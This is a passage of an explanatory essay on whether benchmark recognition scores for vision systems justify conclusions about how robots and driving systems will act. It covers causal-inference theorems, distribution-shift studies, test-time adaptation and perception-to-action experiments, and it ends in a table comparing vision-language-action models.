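The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately. The review covers tests that combine text and pictures but excludes benchmarks that require video or audio, such as the Perception Test. Even so, nearly half of the articles gave no evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed it did. Showing that a benchmark measures something less directly related to its tasks, such as adaptation, is a stronger requirement.

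### What a score does establish

A benchmark score can establish something definite. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe it in terms of two quantities. The first is the average error of a model f on the n test pictures xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], is the model's average loss over an endless supply of pictures from the same source. The test result is a good estimate of this if the test pictures played no part in building the model, are independent samples from that source, and are numerous enough. With 10,000 pictures and an accuracy of 90%, for instance, the standard error is only 0.3 percentage points.

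Any larger conclusion needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M supports the inference I only when combined with the assumptions A. For the delivery robot, one such assumption is that the doors in the building resemble those in the test.

More pictures of the same kind can't confirm that assumption. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined before some date was green. That fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it equally fits the hypothesis that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue. Similarly, a perfect score on door pictures fits both the claim that the system recognises doors and the claim that it recognises doors that a photographer has framed well in daylight. The difference between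 these claims shows only when the robot meets a badly lit door.

Reynolds adds a warning about arguments in several steps. Even if there is good support for each of two inferences C₁ and C₂, it doesn't follow that there is good support for making one after the other:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Suppose one study shows that a vision system recognises shut doors in photographs, and another shows that robots choose a new route when a magnetic sensor detects a shut door. Even if both studies are sound, together they don't show that a robot with the vision system will choose a new route, because the robots in the second study never used it. The earlier figure of 66% confidence in the four-step argument assumed that each step started from the conclusion of the one before, and no such figure can be calculated if the steps don't connect in this way.

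### Two buildings with the same pictures

The case against treating a recognition score as a measure of competent action has three premises:

1. A recognition score depends only on the test's images, their correct labels and the system's answers.
2. Two environments can produce the same images and labels even though the same action has different effects in them.
3. The best action depends on those effects.

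A system can therefore have the same recognition score in both environments but act well in one and fail in the other. This means the score can't establish that the system will act well in the environment it is in. The premise about images and labels is true of any fixed set of recordings, and few people would deny that the best action depends on what actions do. A single example is enough to prove the remaining claim, that two environments can look identical and work differently.

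Two buildings each have a corridor that ends in a shut door with a lever beside it. Pulling the lever opens the door in building A but locks it in building B. A film crew records both corridors while nobody touches the levers, and annotators label the doors, levers and signs. The images and labels from the two buildings are identical.

A robot with a parcel can pull the lever or wait until someone comes through the door. It earns 1 point for delivering on time, 0.5 for delivering late and nothing if the door locks.

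| | Images and labels | Reward for pulling | Reward for waiting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building A | identical | 1 | 0.5 | pull |
| Building B | identical | 0 | 0.5 | wait |

Any vision system gets the same recognition score in both buildings, because every number that goes into the score is the same. Its precision, recall and any other measure calculated from images, labels and answers are also the same. But the best action differs between the buildings, so these measures alone cannot determine which action is best.

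Suppose a robot that knows only what the pictures show pulls the lever with probability p. Its expected regret on the first trip is 0.5(1 − p) in building A and 0.5p in building B. The average over the two buildings is 0.25 for any p, so on average a robot with perfect vision does no better on this trip than one that tosses a coin. If a robot pulls the lever once and remembers what happened, it can act perfectly on every later trip, but the recognition score does not measure this ability.

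A benchmark designer might respond by adding the question "What will happen if someone pulls the lever?" The correct answer would then differ between the buildings, but no system could work it out from the pictures. Finding out requires pulling the lever or getting information from someone who has pulled it.

The argument applies only to open-loop tests, which use recorded data, so the system's outputs don't affect what it sees next. In a closed-loop test they do, and the two buildings would give different results. Many closed-loop tests already exist. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots and for models that predict what a robot will see. Of these, 113 are closed-loop and 43 are open-loop, while the other four turn a model's predictions into actions and score the results. The paper also reports that hardly any of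 the benchmarks test counterfactual ability, meaning the ability to work out what would have happened after a different action.

### Seeing and doing

Nobody touched the lever in those recordings, but adding footage of people using it would help less than one might expect. Suppose new recordings from both buildings show the lever down half the time, and the door is open in 72% of the pictures with the lever down and 28% of those with it up. That would make it look as if pushing the lever down helps to open the door.

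That is correct in building A, where the lever works the door. In building B there is a porter, out of the camera's view, who is at his desk half the time and can open the door from there. While he is in, he keeps the lever down 90% of the time, because it lights a sign to show that the desk is staffed. While he is out, it's down only 10% of the time. The lever also has a fault that sometimes makes the door swing shut. With the porter in, the door is open 80% of the time if the lever is down and 100% if it's up. With the porter out, the figures are 0% and 20%. The lever therefore makes an open door less likely in either case, but the recordings look the same as in building A:

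- Lever down: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 0% = 72%
- Lever up: 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%

A robot that sets the lever itself doesn't change whether the porter is in. In building B, it will find the door open 40% of the time with the lever down and 60% of the time with it up.

Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions about causes into three levels, and a question at one level can be answered only with information from that level or a higher one. The lowest level, seeing, includes questions such as how likely the door is to be open given that the lever is down, written P(open | down). The next level, doing, includes questions such as how likely the door is to be open if the robot puts the lever down, written P(open | do(down)). In building A both probabilities are 72%, but in building B the first is 72% and the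 second is 40%. The highest level, imagining, covers what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that the gap between these levels is the normal case. In plain words, their causal hierarchy theorem states that complete knowledge of what an observer would see almost never determines what would happen if someone acted. In symbols, let L₁(M) be all the facts about seeing in a causal model M, and L₂(M) all the facts about doing. For almost every model M* there is another model M such that

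L₁(M) = L₁(M*) but L₂(M) ≠ L₂(M*)

As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) explains, "almost every" technically means that the exceptions have measure zero, like the chance that a dart will land on one exact point. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) adds that observational data never determine all the effects of interventions unless the researcher adds assumptions.

The theorem applies to recognition scores. A vision system's expected error is an average over the images and labels that occur in the environment, so it belongs to the level of seeing, while the expected reward of an action belongs to the level of doing. If two environments are identical in everything an observer can see, a system will have the same expected error in both, but the same actions may earn different rewards.

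### Low regret and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that, under certain conditions, a system has to know nearly all the causal facts that bear on its reward in order to adapt. They consider a system that bases its decisions on what it observes and keeps its regret below some limit δ after each of a very large set of changes. Someone who knew only the system's decision rule under each change could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. The errors in the reconstructed probabilities are zero when δ is zero, and grow in proportion to δ while δ is small.

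The proof looks for the point at which the system changes its mind. Suppose a robot in building B must choose a route before it can see the door. Going through the door earns 1 point if it's open and 0 if it's shut, and the long way round always earns 0.5. The robot learns that a contractor has fixed the lever in the down position with probability q, and has otherwise wedged the door open. The chance of an open door is

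q × 0.4 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 0.6q

A robot with no regret uses the door until this chance falls to 0.5, which happens at q = 5/6. An onlooker who sees it switch there can infer that P(open | do(down)) is 1 − 0.5/q = 0.4, a causal fact that could not be determined from the recordings. If the robot switched a little late, at q = 0.9, its regret would be up to 0.04 and the onlooker would infer 0.44. Richens and Everitt show that enough mixtures of this kind reveal every cause that affects the reward, including relations between things the system never observes.

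They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. Pictures and labels alone don't generally determine such a model, so a system might learn everything about them and still lack what it needs to cope with all these changes.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The system copes with every mixture of "local" changes, which alter one variable without reference to the others, and it does so for all the variables in the environment.
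- It receives a description of the change and doesn't retrain or experiment afterwards.
- Its decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward.
- At least some changes in the environment alter which decision is best.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions, which again have measure zero.

Telling the system about the change makes the task easier, because a system that had low regret without the description could ignore it. Adapting without the description therefore requires at least the knowledge that the easier task does.

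The ban on experiments is a more serious restriction, because it excludes most of the adaptation in the earlier examples. The robot that pushed three times and then pulled, the bacterium and Ashby's homeostat all found out what worked by trying things, and they needed no causal model beforehand. Ashby later wrote a paper with Roger Conant that people often cite for the claim that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Richens and Everitt point out that its theorem is much weaker than that, and present their own theorem as a more precise version.

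The theorem also excludes the original lever problem, in which the robot's own action opens or locks the door. Richens and Everitt expected that it could be extended to such cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025) covers systems that pursue goals in environments that their actions change, and gives a procedure for recovering a world model from them. But it also proves that a system that considers only the immediate result of each action can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world. Whether good performance implies a causal model therefore depends on how far ahead the task requires the system to plan.

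### What the theorems leave open

Besides labelled pictures, modern systems learn from films of people opening doors, repair manuals, and accounts of experiments in which somebody pulled a lever and recorded the result. A system that had read building B's maintenance log might know about the faulty lever without having touched it. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because such text contains information about the effects of actions.

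Better recordings can sometimes supply such facts too. If the camera in building B had also shown the porter, an observer could compare like with like, taking the figures for his presence and his absence separately and weighting each by how often it occurs:

P(open | do(down)) = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 0% = 40%

Watching alone gives the right answer, assuming that nothing else affects both the lever and the door. In this case, a system that recognises more of the scene has a better basis for action.

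Some experimental evidence also suggests that a network can learn more than surface patterns from records of other people's actions. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study in which a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. When the experimenters altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside its training data. Othello is a favourable case, however, because the list of moves fully determines the position.

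The theorems also concern what data or a test can determine, and a system may be right about something its data don't settle. Most levers next to doors open them, because designers want people to be able to use their buildings. If 95% of buildings are like building A, a robot that always pulls has an average regret of only 0.025 on its first trip. The causal hierarchy theorem covers all possible causal models, including many that describe buildings no architect would build. A robot with sensible expectations about buildings will do far better than the theorem guarantees, though its recognition score won't show whether it has those expectations.

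No real task requires a system to adapt to as many changes as Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes. They assume that the system copes with every local change to every variable, and they expect that a system which copes with fewer changes needs only part of the causal model. For example, a delivery robot has to know what locks a door, what makes a floor slippery and what closes a lift, but it can deliver every parcel without knowing how the ventilation works.

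## Whether recognition holds up when conditions change

A delivery robot has to recognise the doors and signs of a building that no benchmark included before it can use any knowledge of locks and lifts. Step 1 of the inference assumes that a system with a high score will recognise them. Researchers test this assumption by changing the pictures in a known way and measuring how far the accuracy of high-scoring systems falls. They use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used to obtain a score and the data a system meets later.

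### New photographs of familiar objects

A new set of pictures collected in the same way as the old one is about the mildest shift possible. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made such a set, ImageNetV2, for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected photographs that Flickr users had uploaded at about the same time as the originals, hired workers on the same online marketplace to check them, and kept 10,000. Every model was less accurate on the new pictures. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best model and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

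A drop this large on 10,000 pictures can't be due to chance. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. This is evidence against the suspicion that the drop came from years of tuning models to the old test pictures, which should have made the newest models lose the most. The new pictures were probably a little harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the original accuracies came back almost exactly. About 11 points of accuracy therefore depended on a detail of picture selection that few people who quoted the scores would have known about.

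Barbu and colleagues changed much more with ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 pictures of movable indoor objects, with more varied viewpoints, rotations and surroundings than ImageNet has. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that leading models did about 40–45% worse on the 113 categories that the two sets share. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticizes this comparison because many of the pictures show several things, while the models had to name a single object. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) estimates that a gap of at least 15% would remain even if the pictures were cropped to the right object. Clutter may therefore account for up to two-thirds of the drop. But the larger figure is still relevant to robots, because their cameras also pick up clutter.

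### Corrupted pictures and new locations

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged the ImageNet pictures by computer. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and sensor noise, at five levels of severity. For each kind c, they add up a model's error rates E over the five levels s and divide by AlexNet's total:

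CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

AlexNet misclassified 43.5% of clean pictures and ResNet-50, a later network, misclassified 23.9%, or 55% as many. On corrupted pictures, ResNet-50 made 76.7% as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over the 15 kinds of corruption. Anyone who judged progress by the clean scores alone would therefore have overestimated the improvement on corrupted pictures.

Real changes of place alter many things at once. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of shifts that arise in actual use. In one task, models learn to identify animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and are tested on photographs from cameras in other places. In another, they learn from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 to 2018, with the score based only on the region of the world where the model does worst. In a third,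 models judge whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, and the test samples come from a hospital that stains and photographs its slides differently.

### Accuracy on the line

These drops would matter less if they were predictable. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted pictures against its accuracy on the original kind. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, whatever the model's design, training time or amount of data from the original source.

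The line is straightest after a conversion called the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. If a is a model's original accuracy and b its accuracy after the shift, the relation is

Φ⁻¹(b) = m · Φ⁻¹(a) + c

Two of the ImageNetV2 results are enough to draw such a line. AlexNet's accuracies on the original and new pictures convert to 0.16 and −0.15, and the best model's convert to 0.95 and 0.59, which gives m ≈ 0.94 and c ≈ −0.305. A third model, ResNet-152, scored 78.3% on the original pictures, or 0.78 after conversion. The line predicts 0.94 × 0.78 − 0.305 ≈ 0.43 for the new pictures, which converts back to about 67%, and Recht and colleagues measured 67.0%.

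A model that scores 95% on the original pictures would score about 89% on the new ones if it stayed on this line. That six-point drop would roughly double the number of mistakes it makes.

How well a line fits depends on the shift. In this selection from Miller and colleagues' results, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten classes:

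| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
| New wildlife cameras, models trained on ImageNet first | 0.881 |
| New wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 with random noise | 0.44 |

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why lines appear. In it, each of two classes is a cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift moves the centres of the clouds closer together by a factor α, widens the clouds by a factor γ, and pushes everything in a random direction. In so many dimensions, a random push almost never points along the direction that a classifier uses to separate the classes, so the accuracies follow a line with slope α/γ. The theory also predicts a worse fit if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. When the researchers replaced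 the random noise on CIFAR-10 with noise that varied in the same pattern as the pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

### Where the line breaks

The tumour task is the most worrying exception. Models that were right 95% of the time on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. The original scores would have given a hospital almost no help in choosing which model to buy.

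Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features, the relation can even reverse, so that models with higher original accuracy have lower accuracy after a shift. For example, a model might fit wrongly labelled photographs by using details such as wall colour. This does little harm until a robot using the model enters a building with different walls.

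Models can also sit above the line. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from web pictures and their accompanying text, and it lost much less accuracy than earlier models under many natural shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) separates the possible causes and attributes almost all of the gain to the choice of training data and little of it to the use of language. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) likewise credits the diversity of the data rather than the amount. It adds that further training on one kind of picture can raise accuracy on that kind while making a model less robust on others. A company that further trains its robot on photographs of one office might therefore make it less reliable in another office.

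One effect of web-scale training is to make unfamiliar conditions familiar, since a model that has learned from thousands of dim corridors faces less of a shift in another one. But the best 2026 models answer inconsistently on *Humanity's First Exam*, which shows that this training hasn't made recognition dependable.

### Adjusting the model during use

Engineers can also let a trained model change during use. One method, test-time adaptation, adjusts the model using unlabelled incoming data. This changes what the system recognises but not its policy for choosing actions.

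Many such methods build on Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, designed around the observation that a model's confident answers are more often right. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the model's own predictions, where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Entropy is zero when the model is certain. With two classes, it peaks at 0.69 when the model gives each of them 50%.

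Tent uses the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal x:

x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

For each batch of pictures, Tent recalculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. It then takes a gradient step, adjusting the scale γ and the shift β slightly to lower the average entropy, and uses the new values on the next batch. Together γ and β make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed.

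Suppose a robot's vision system has to say whether doors are open or shut. It gives each picture a score z and calculates the probability that the door is open as p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). To keep the example small, let Tent adjust only one shift, β, which adds directly to every score. With a step size η, lowering the entropy changes β by

Δβ = η × the average of z · p(1 − p)

In dim light, the system scores two open doors at 1.5 and −0.2. These scores correspond to probabilities of 82% and 45% that each door is open, so it gets the second door wrong. The average in the formula is 0.087, so with η = 4 the shift rises by 0.35. The probabilities become 86% and 54%, and both answers are now right because the confident score for the first door raised the shift enough to bring the second door above 50%.

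In still dimmer light, the same two open doors might get scores of −1.5 and 0.2, or probabilities of 18% and 55%. The arithmetic is the same with the signs reversed, so the probabilities become 14% and 46%. The system now gets both doors wrong and is more confident on average. Tent uses no labels in this calculation, so it can't distinguish this case from the one where it helped.

In practice, Tent can either lower or raise a model's error rate. On ImageNet-C, it reduced the error rate to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% from recalculating μ and σ alone. But when Wang and colleagues tested it on a model trained on handwritten digits and applied to photographs of house numbers, the error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

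### What happens over millions of pictures

A robot that works for months would make a great many of these adjustments. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as earlier tests. In each stream, one corruption gradually gives way to another, much as fog turns to rain. The difficulty was kept constant for a model that does not adapt, so any lasting decline in accuracy had to come from the adjustments.

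On the easiest streams, the unadapted network averaged 34.1% and Tent 3.9%. Recalculating only μ and σ gave 42.6% and never fell below the unadapted model, presumably because it starts afresh with each batch, so errors cannot build up. EATA, which keeps the weights near their starting values, reached 48.2%. But when Press and colleagues used it with a different type of network on harder streams, it scored 38.5%, while the same network scored 42.0% without adaptation.

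The paper's own remedy, RDumb, restores the original model after every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 pictures. It scored 49.3% on the easiest streams and beat or matched every earlier method overall. This works because a method of this kind reaches its best accuracy within about 200 steps, so it recovers quickly from a reset. Like the robot that pulled the rehung door and then forgot, RDumb has to relearn the same thing each time.

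Press and colleagues also examined the weights of a collapsing model and found that they grew very large, but only after the model had lost its accuracy. An engineer who monitored the weights would therefore notice the collapse too late.

Later work has refined these methods without removing the problem. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, describes methods that skip the most uncertain images or keep a stable memory of earlier ones, and notes that errors can still accumulate. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also finds the decline over long streams under other kinds of shift and in newer methods that use a slowly changing copy of the model to guide updates. It criticises RDumb because accuracy drops sharply after every reset. Its own method works without choosing a reset interval and performs about as well as RDumb.

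### The world moves while the model computes

Every score so far compares a system's answer with the image it was given, but a robot needs to know where things are when the answer arrives. If a visitor crosses the corridor at 1.5 metres per second and the vision system takes 0.2 seconds to answer, the visitor has moved 0.3 metres by then. Suppose the visitor is 0.5 metres wide and the system drew a perfect box around them in the image. The old box and the new position share 0.2 metres of a combined width of 0.8 metres, an overlap of 25%, which counts as an error under the usual 50% rule.

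*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) includes processing delay in the score. At each moment, its test compares the system's latest finished answer with the true state of the scene. On street video, this lowered average precision from 38.0 to 6.2. Adding software that tracks objects, predicts where they will be and decides which frames to process raised it to 17.8. Sometimes the best decision was to wait for a fresh frame. With simulated unlimited processors, the figure rose only to 20.3.

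Delay can also reverse the ranking of models, which most of the shifts in pictures did not do. Sela, Gog and colleagues (2022) compared systems that track objects in video from Waymo's cars in *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments*. The system with the largest model scored 38.9 on the ordinary test and 16.2 on the streaming test. One with a smaller model scored 32.1 and 26.7, so choosing between them by the ordinary score would have meant picking the worse system for the road. Larger models did better in difficult scenes with little motion, such as a queue of cars in sun glare, while smaller ones did better when the car was turning.

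Better design can recover much of the loss caused by delay. *StreamYOLO* (2022) describes a fast detector that learns to predict the next frame. With extra training data and larger images, the detector reached a streaming score of 42.3 on the street video that Li and colleagues had used. But a score from single images doesn't show whether a detector's design has reduced the loss from delay.

### Stop signs, weather and distance

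Distance sets the deadline for recognition in driving. A car travelling at s kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of r seconds and a friction coefficient f between tyres and road, needs this many metres to stop comfortably:

d = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran five widely used detectors on simulated drives towards a stop sign. To pass, a detector had to reach an average confidence of 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, the stopping distance at 30 miles per hour on dry asphalt. One set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction.

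The detectors passed in many of the scenarios. Fog and a low sun impaired detection more than other weather conditions, but the detectors could also fail in clear weather. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, confidence was near zero at the stopping distance and exceeded 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. A car with a one-second reaction time travels 13.4 metres before it starts to brake. At night in the rain, with the same ambulance, confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car got closer, and then rose again.

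Two runs with a real car and a person partly blocking the sign gave similar results. At 10 miles per hour, confidence dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 some 10 metres from the sign, then recovered. At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance. Because all five missed it together, a safety system that checks for disagreement between detectors would not have raised an alarm.

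These detectors learned from general photographs and used only camera images, so the distances are weak evidence about commercial driverless cars, which also have other sensors and maps. Vassilev and colleagues add that their simulator renders weather crudely and that they tested only one kind of sign. Two studies from 2025 still support the general pattern. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, altered the camera images of two driver-assistance systems, but only as far as they could still make out the scene themselves. Every category of alteration caused failures, though retraining on altered images helped the systems in new environments.

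Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, photographed a car and a dummy pedestrian on a test track at distances of 4 to 250 metres. They propose reporting the greatest distance at which detection quality still exceeds a chosen threshold with a chosen probability. In one highway example, the detector's confidence in the car ahead stayed above 0.90 nearby but dipped as low as 0.24 at 70 metres or more. An average over all frames would not show the distance at which confidence drops.

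### From a score to a particular building

Step 1 holds in a weaker form than people usually assume. For many shifts, a benchmark score is a good guide to which of several models of similar speed will recognise more in a new place. It doesn't give the accuracy there, and the tumour task shows that even the ranking can fail without warning. A building manager can largely fill this gap by testing the robot's vision on the premises. If the robot reads 90% of 400 labelled pictures correctly, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. The pictures have to include some taken at night, some taken from far away and some with obstructed signs, and the robot's own computer has to process them at working speed.

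Passing such a test would show that the robot's vision is robust, but not that the robot adapts. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 26 metres to stop on a dry road and 51 on a wet one. If it recognises stop signs equally well in rain and sunshine but brakes at the same point in both, it will drive past the signs in the rain.

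## Whether better recognition produces better action

The car that drives past stop signs in the rain shows that good recognition doesn't always lead to good action. Researchers have tested step 2 of the inference in two ways. Some improve only the vision part of a system and see whether its behaviour improves. Others compare many systems and check whether those with higher recognition scores also do better at a task.

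### A case where step 2 holds exactly

Control theory supplies a simple case in which better recognition always produces better action. Suppose a delivery robot has to follow the centre line of a corridor. At step t it is a distance xₜ to one side of the line, it makes a steering correction uₜ, and bumps in the floor add a random push wₜ:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ

The robot's software computes an estimate x̂ₜ of xₜ from camera images. The correction that keeps x² smallest on average is uₜ = −x̂ₜ, the same correction the robot would make if the estimate were certain. Its next distance from the line is then the estimation error plus the push, so the average of x² is P + W, where P is the variance of the estimation error and W is the variance of the push.

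If the vision system's typical error is 10 cm and a typical push is 5 cm, the squares add up to 100 + 25 = 125, and the square root gives a typical distance of about 11 cm from the line. Halving the vision error reduces the sum to 25 + 25 = 50 and the distance to about 7 cm.

This is an instance of the separation principle, which control theorists proved in the 1960s. An engineer can design the best possible estimator without knowing what the robot will do with the estimates, design the best controller as if the estimates were exact, and connect the two, and no combined design would do better. The standard proof assumes that the robot responds in proportion to its controls, that the noise follows a normal distribution, that penalties grow with the square of the deviations, and that the engineer knows the equations of motion.

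A change in the environment can break the last of these assumptions. Suppose a cleaner polishes the floor, and each correction now moves the robot twice as far. If the robot knows its position perfectly but keeps its old rule, then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2xₜ + wₜ = −xₜ + wₜ

Suppose a robot following a line corrects its position by twice the right amount. From 10 cm left of the line, it swings to about 10 cm right and back again, and the effects of any pushes add up until it hits a wall. Better vision can't help, because the robot already knows where it is. It has to halve its corrections. Treating perception and control as separate problems also fails when a robot's movements affect how well it can see, since driving to a corner just to look around it may then be useful.

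### Drivers with perfect vision

By 2019, researchers were training networks to turn camera images directly into steering, with no separate vision component. Some wondered whether robots still needed the maps of depth, objects and motion that computer vision produces. *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun, 2019) tested this in video games. Its networks learned to steer a car and a dirt bike in *Grand Theft Auto V* by imitating the game's autopilot, and to fight opponents in *Doom*.

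Some networks received only the camera image. Others also received exact maps from the game's software, showing how far away each point was, what kind of object it belonged to and how it was moving. A third group received the same kinds of maps, but a small vision network had estimated them from the image.

| Task | Image only | With estimated maps | With exact maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| City routes completed | 35% | 56% | 67% |
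| Off-road routes completed | 42% | 64% | 89% |
| Enemies killed per game | 29.6 | 34.0 | 36.2 |

Because only the visual information changed, the experiment is good evidence that recognition contributes to action. Some kinds of recognition helped much more than others. In the city, exact object labels alone raised the success rate to 54%, exact depth to 48%, and the true colour of surfaces to only 40%.

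The tests took place in parts of the game world where the networks had never driven. On routes they had trained on, networks with and without maps had completion rates of 94% to 100%. Explicit vision therefore helped the networks apply their driving skill in new places. Zhou and colleagues also found that a network with exact maps did better in new areas than an image-only network with ten times as much training.

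Even so, the drivers with exact maps failed on a third of the city routes. Their maps had no depth or labelling errors, so better scores on those vision tasks could not have prevented these failures.

### Sixteen detectors and one planner

In many driving systems, a detector draws boxes around other road users and a planner uses the boxes to choose a path. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) paired each of 16 detectors with the same planner. Each pair drove 36 routes in the CARLA driving simulator. The driving score is the share of a route that the car completes, multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

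The researchers compared several ways of scoring detection. One was average precision. Another was the nuScenes Detection Score, which matches boxes by the distance between their centres and gives extra credit for accurate position, size, heading and speed. They also measured how far the planner's path shifted when it received the detected objects instead of the true ones. The table shows the strength of each correlation, ignoring its sign:

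| Offline measure | Driving score | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |

These relationships are strong, and they are useful in practice because calculating the offline measures took about four minutes, while driving all the routes with one detector took three days. Surprisingly, the measure based on the planner's own output did worst of the three.

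The design favoured a high correlation, though. Schreier and colleagues calculated the detection scores from the same drives that produced the driving scores, so no detector faced anything while driving that its detection score didn't cover. The planner also got the lane positions and traffic light states from the simulator. The 16 detectors came from eight designs, each at two stages of training, and the half-trained versions probably widened the range of quality. If all 16 count as independent, a measured correlation of 0.805 is compatible with a true one between about 0.51 and 0.93.

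The correlation is imperfect partly because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a robot passes 100 people, half of them 2 metres away and half 20 metres away. One detector misses ten of the distant people and another misses ten of the near ones. Both find 90%, but only the second is likely to make the robot run into somebody. Weighting each person by 1 divided by their distance gives the first detector a score of 98% and the second 82%.

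When Schreier and colleagues weighted average precision in this way, its correlation with collisions rose from 0.903 to 0.955. But its correlation with the driving score fell, because the weighting gives higher scores to cautious systems that complete less of the route. Which recognition score is best therefore depends on whether the buyer cares more about safety or about completing the route.

### Nine vision-language models as robot policies

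Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model instead of a separate detector and planner. This is a vision-language model trained further to output robot movements. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a better vision-language model makes a better robot policy.

They took nine openly available models and gave each the same small additional network, less than 1% of the total size, to convert the model's internal signals into movements of a robot arm. They then trained each whole model on recordings of successful movements. At every step the policy received an instruction and one camera image, but no readings from the arm's joints. The tests used three simulated benchmarks:

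- Calvin sets chains of five tabletop tasks. The policies train on three scenes and face a fourth with different colours, and the score is the average number of tasks completed per chain.
- SimplerEnv tests policies in simulation after training on recordings of a real robot arm. There are four tasks with 24 attempts each.
- Libero's hardest set has ten long tasks with 50 attempts each.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero |
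|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3VL-30B-A3B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

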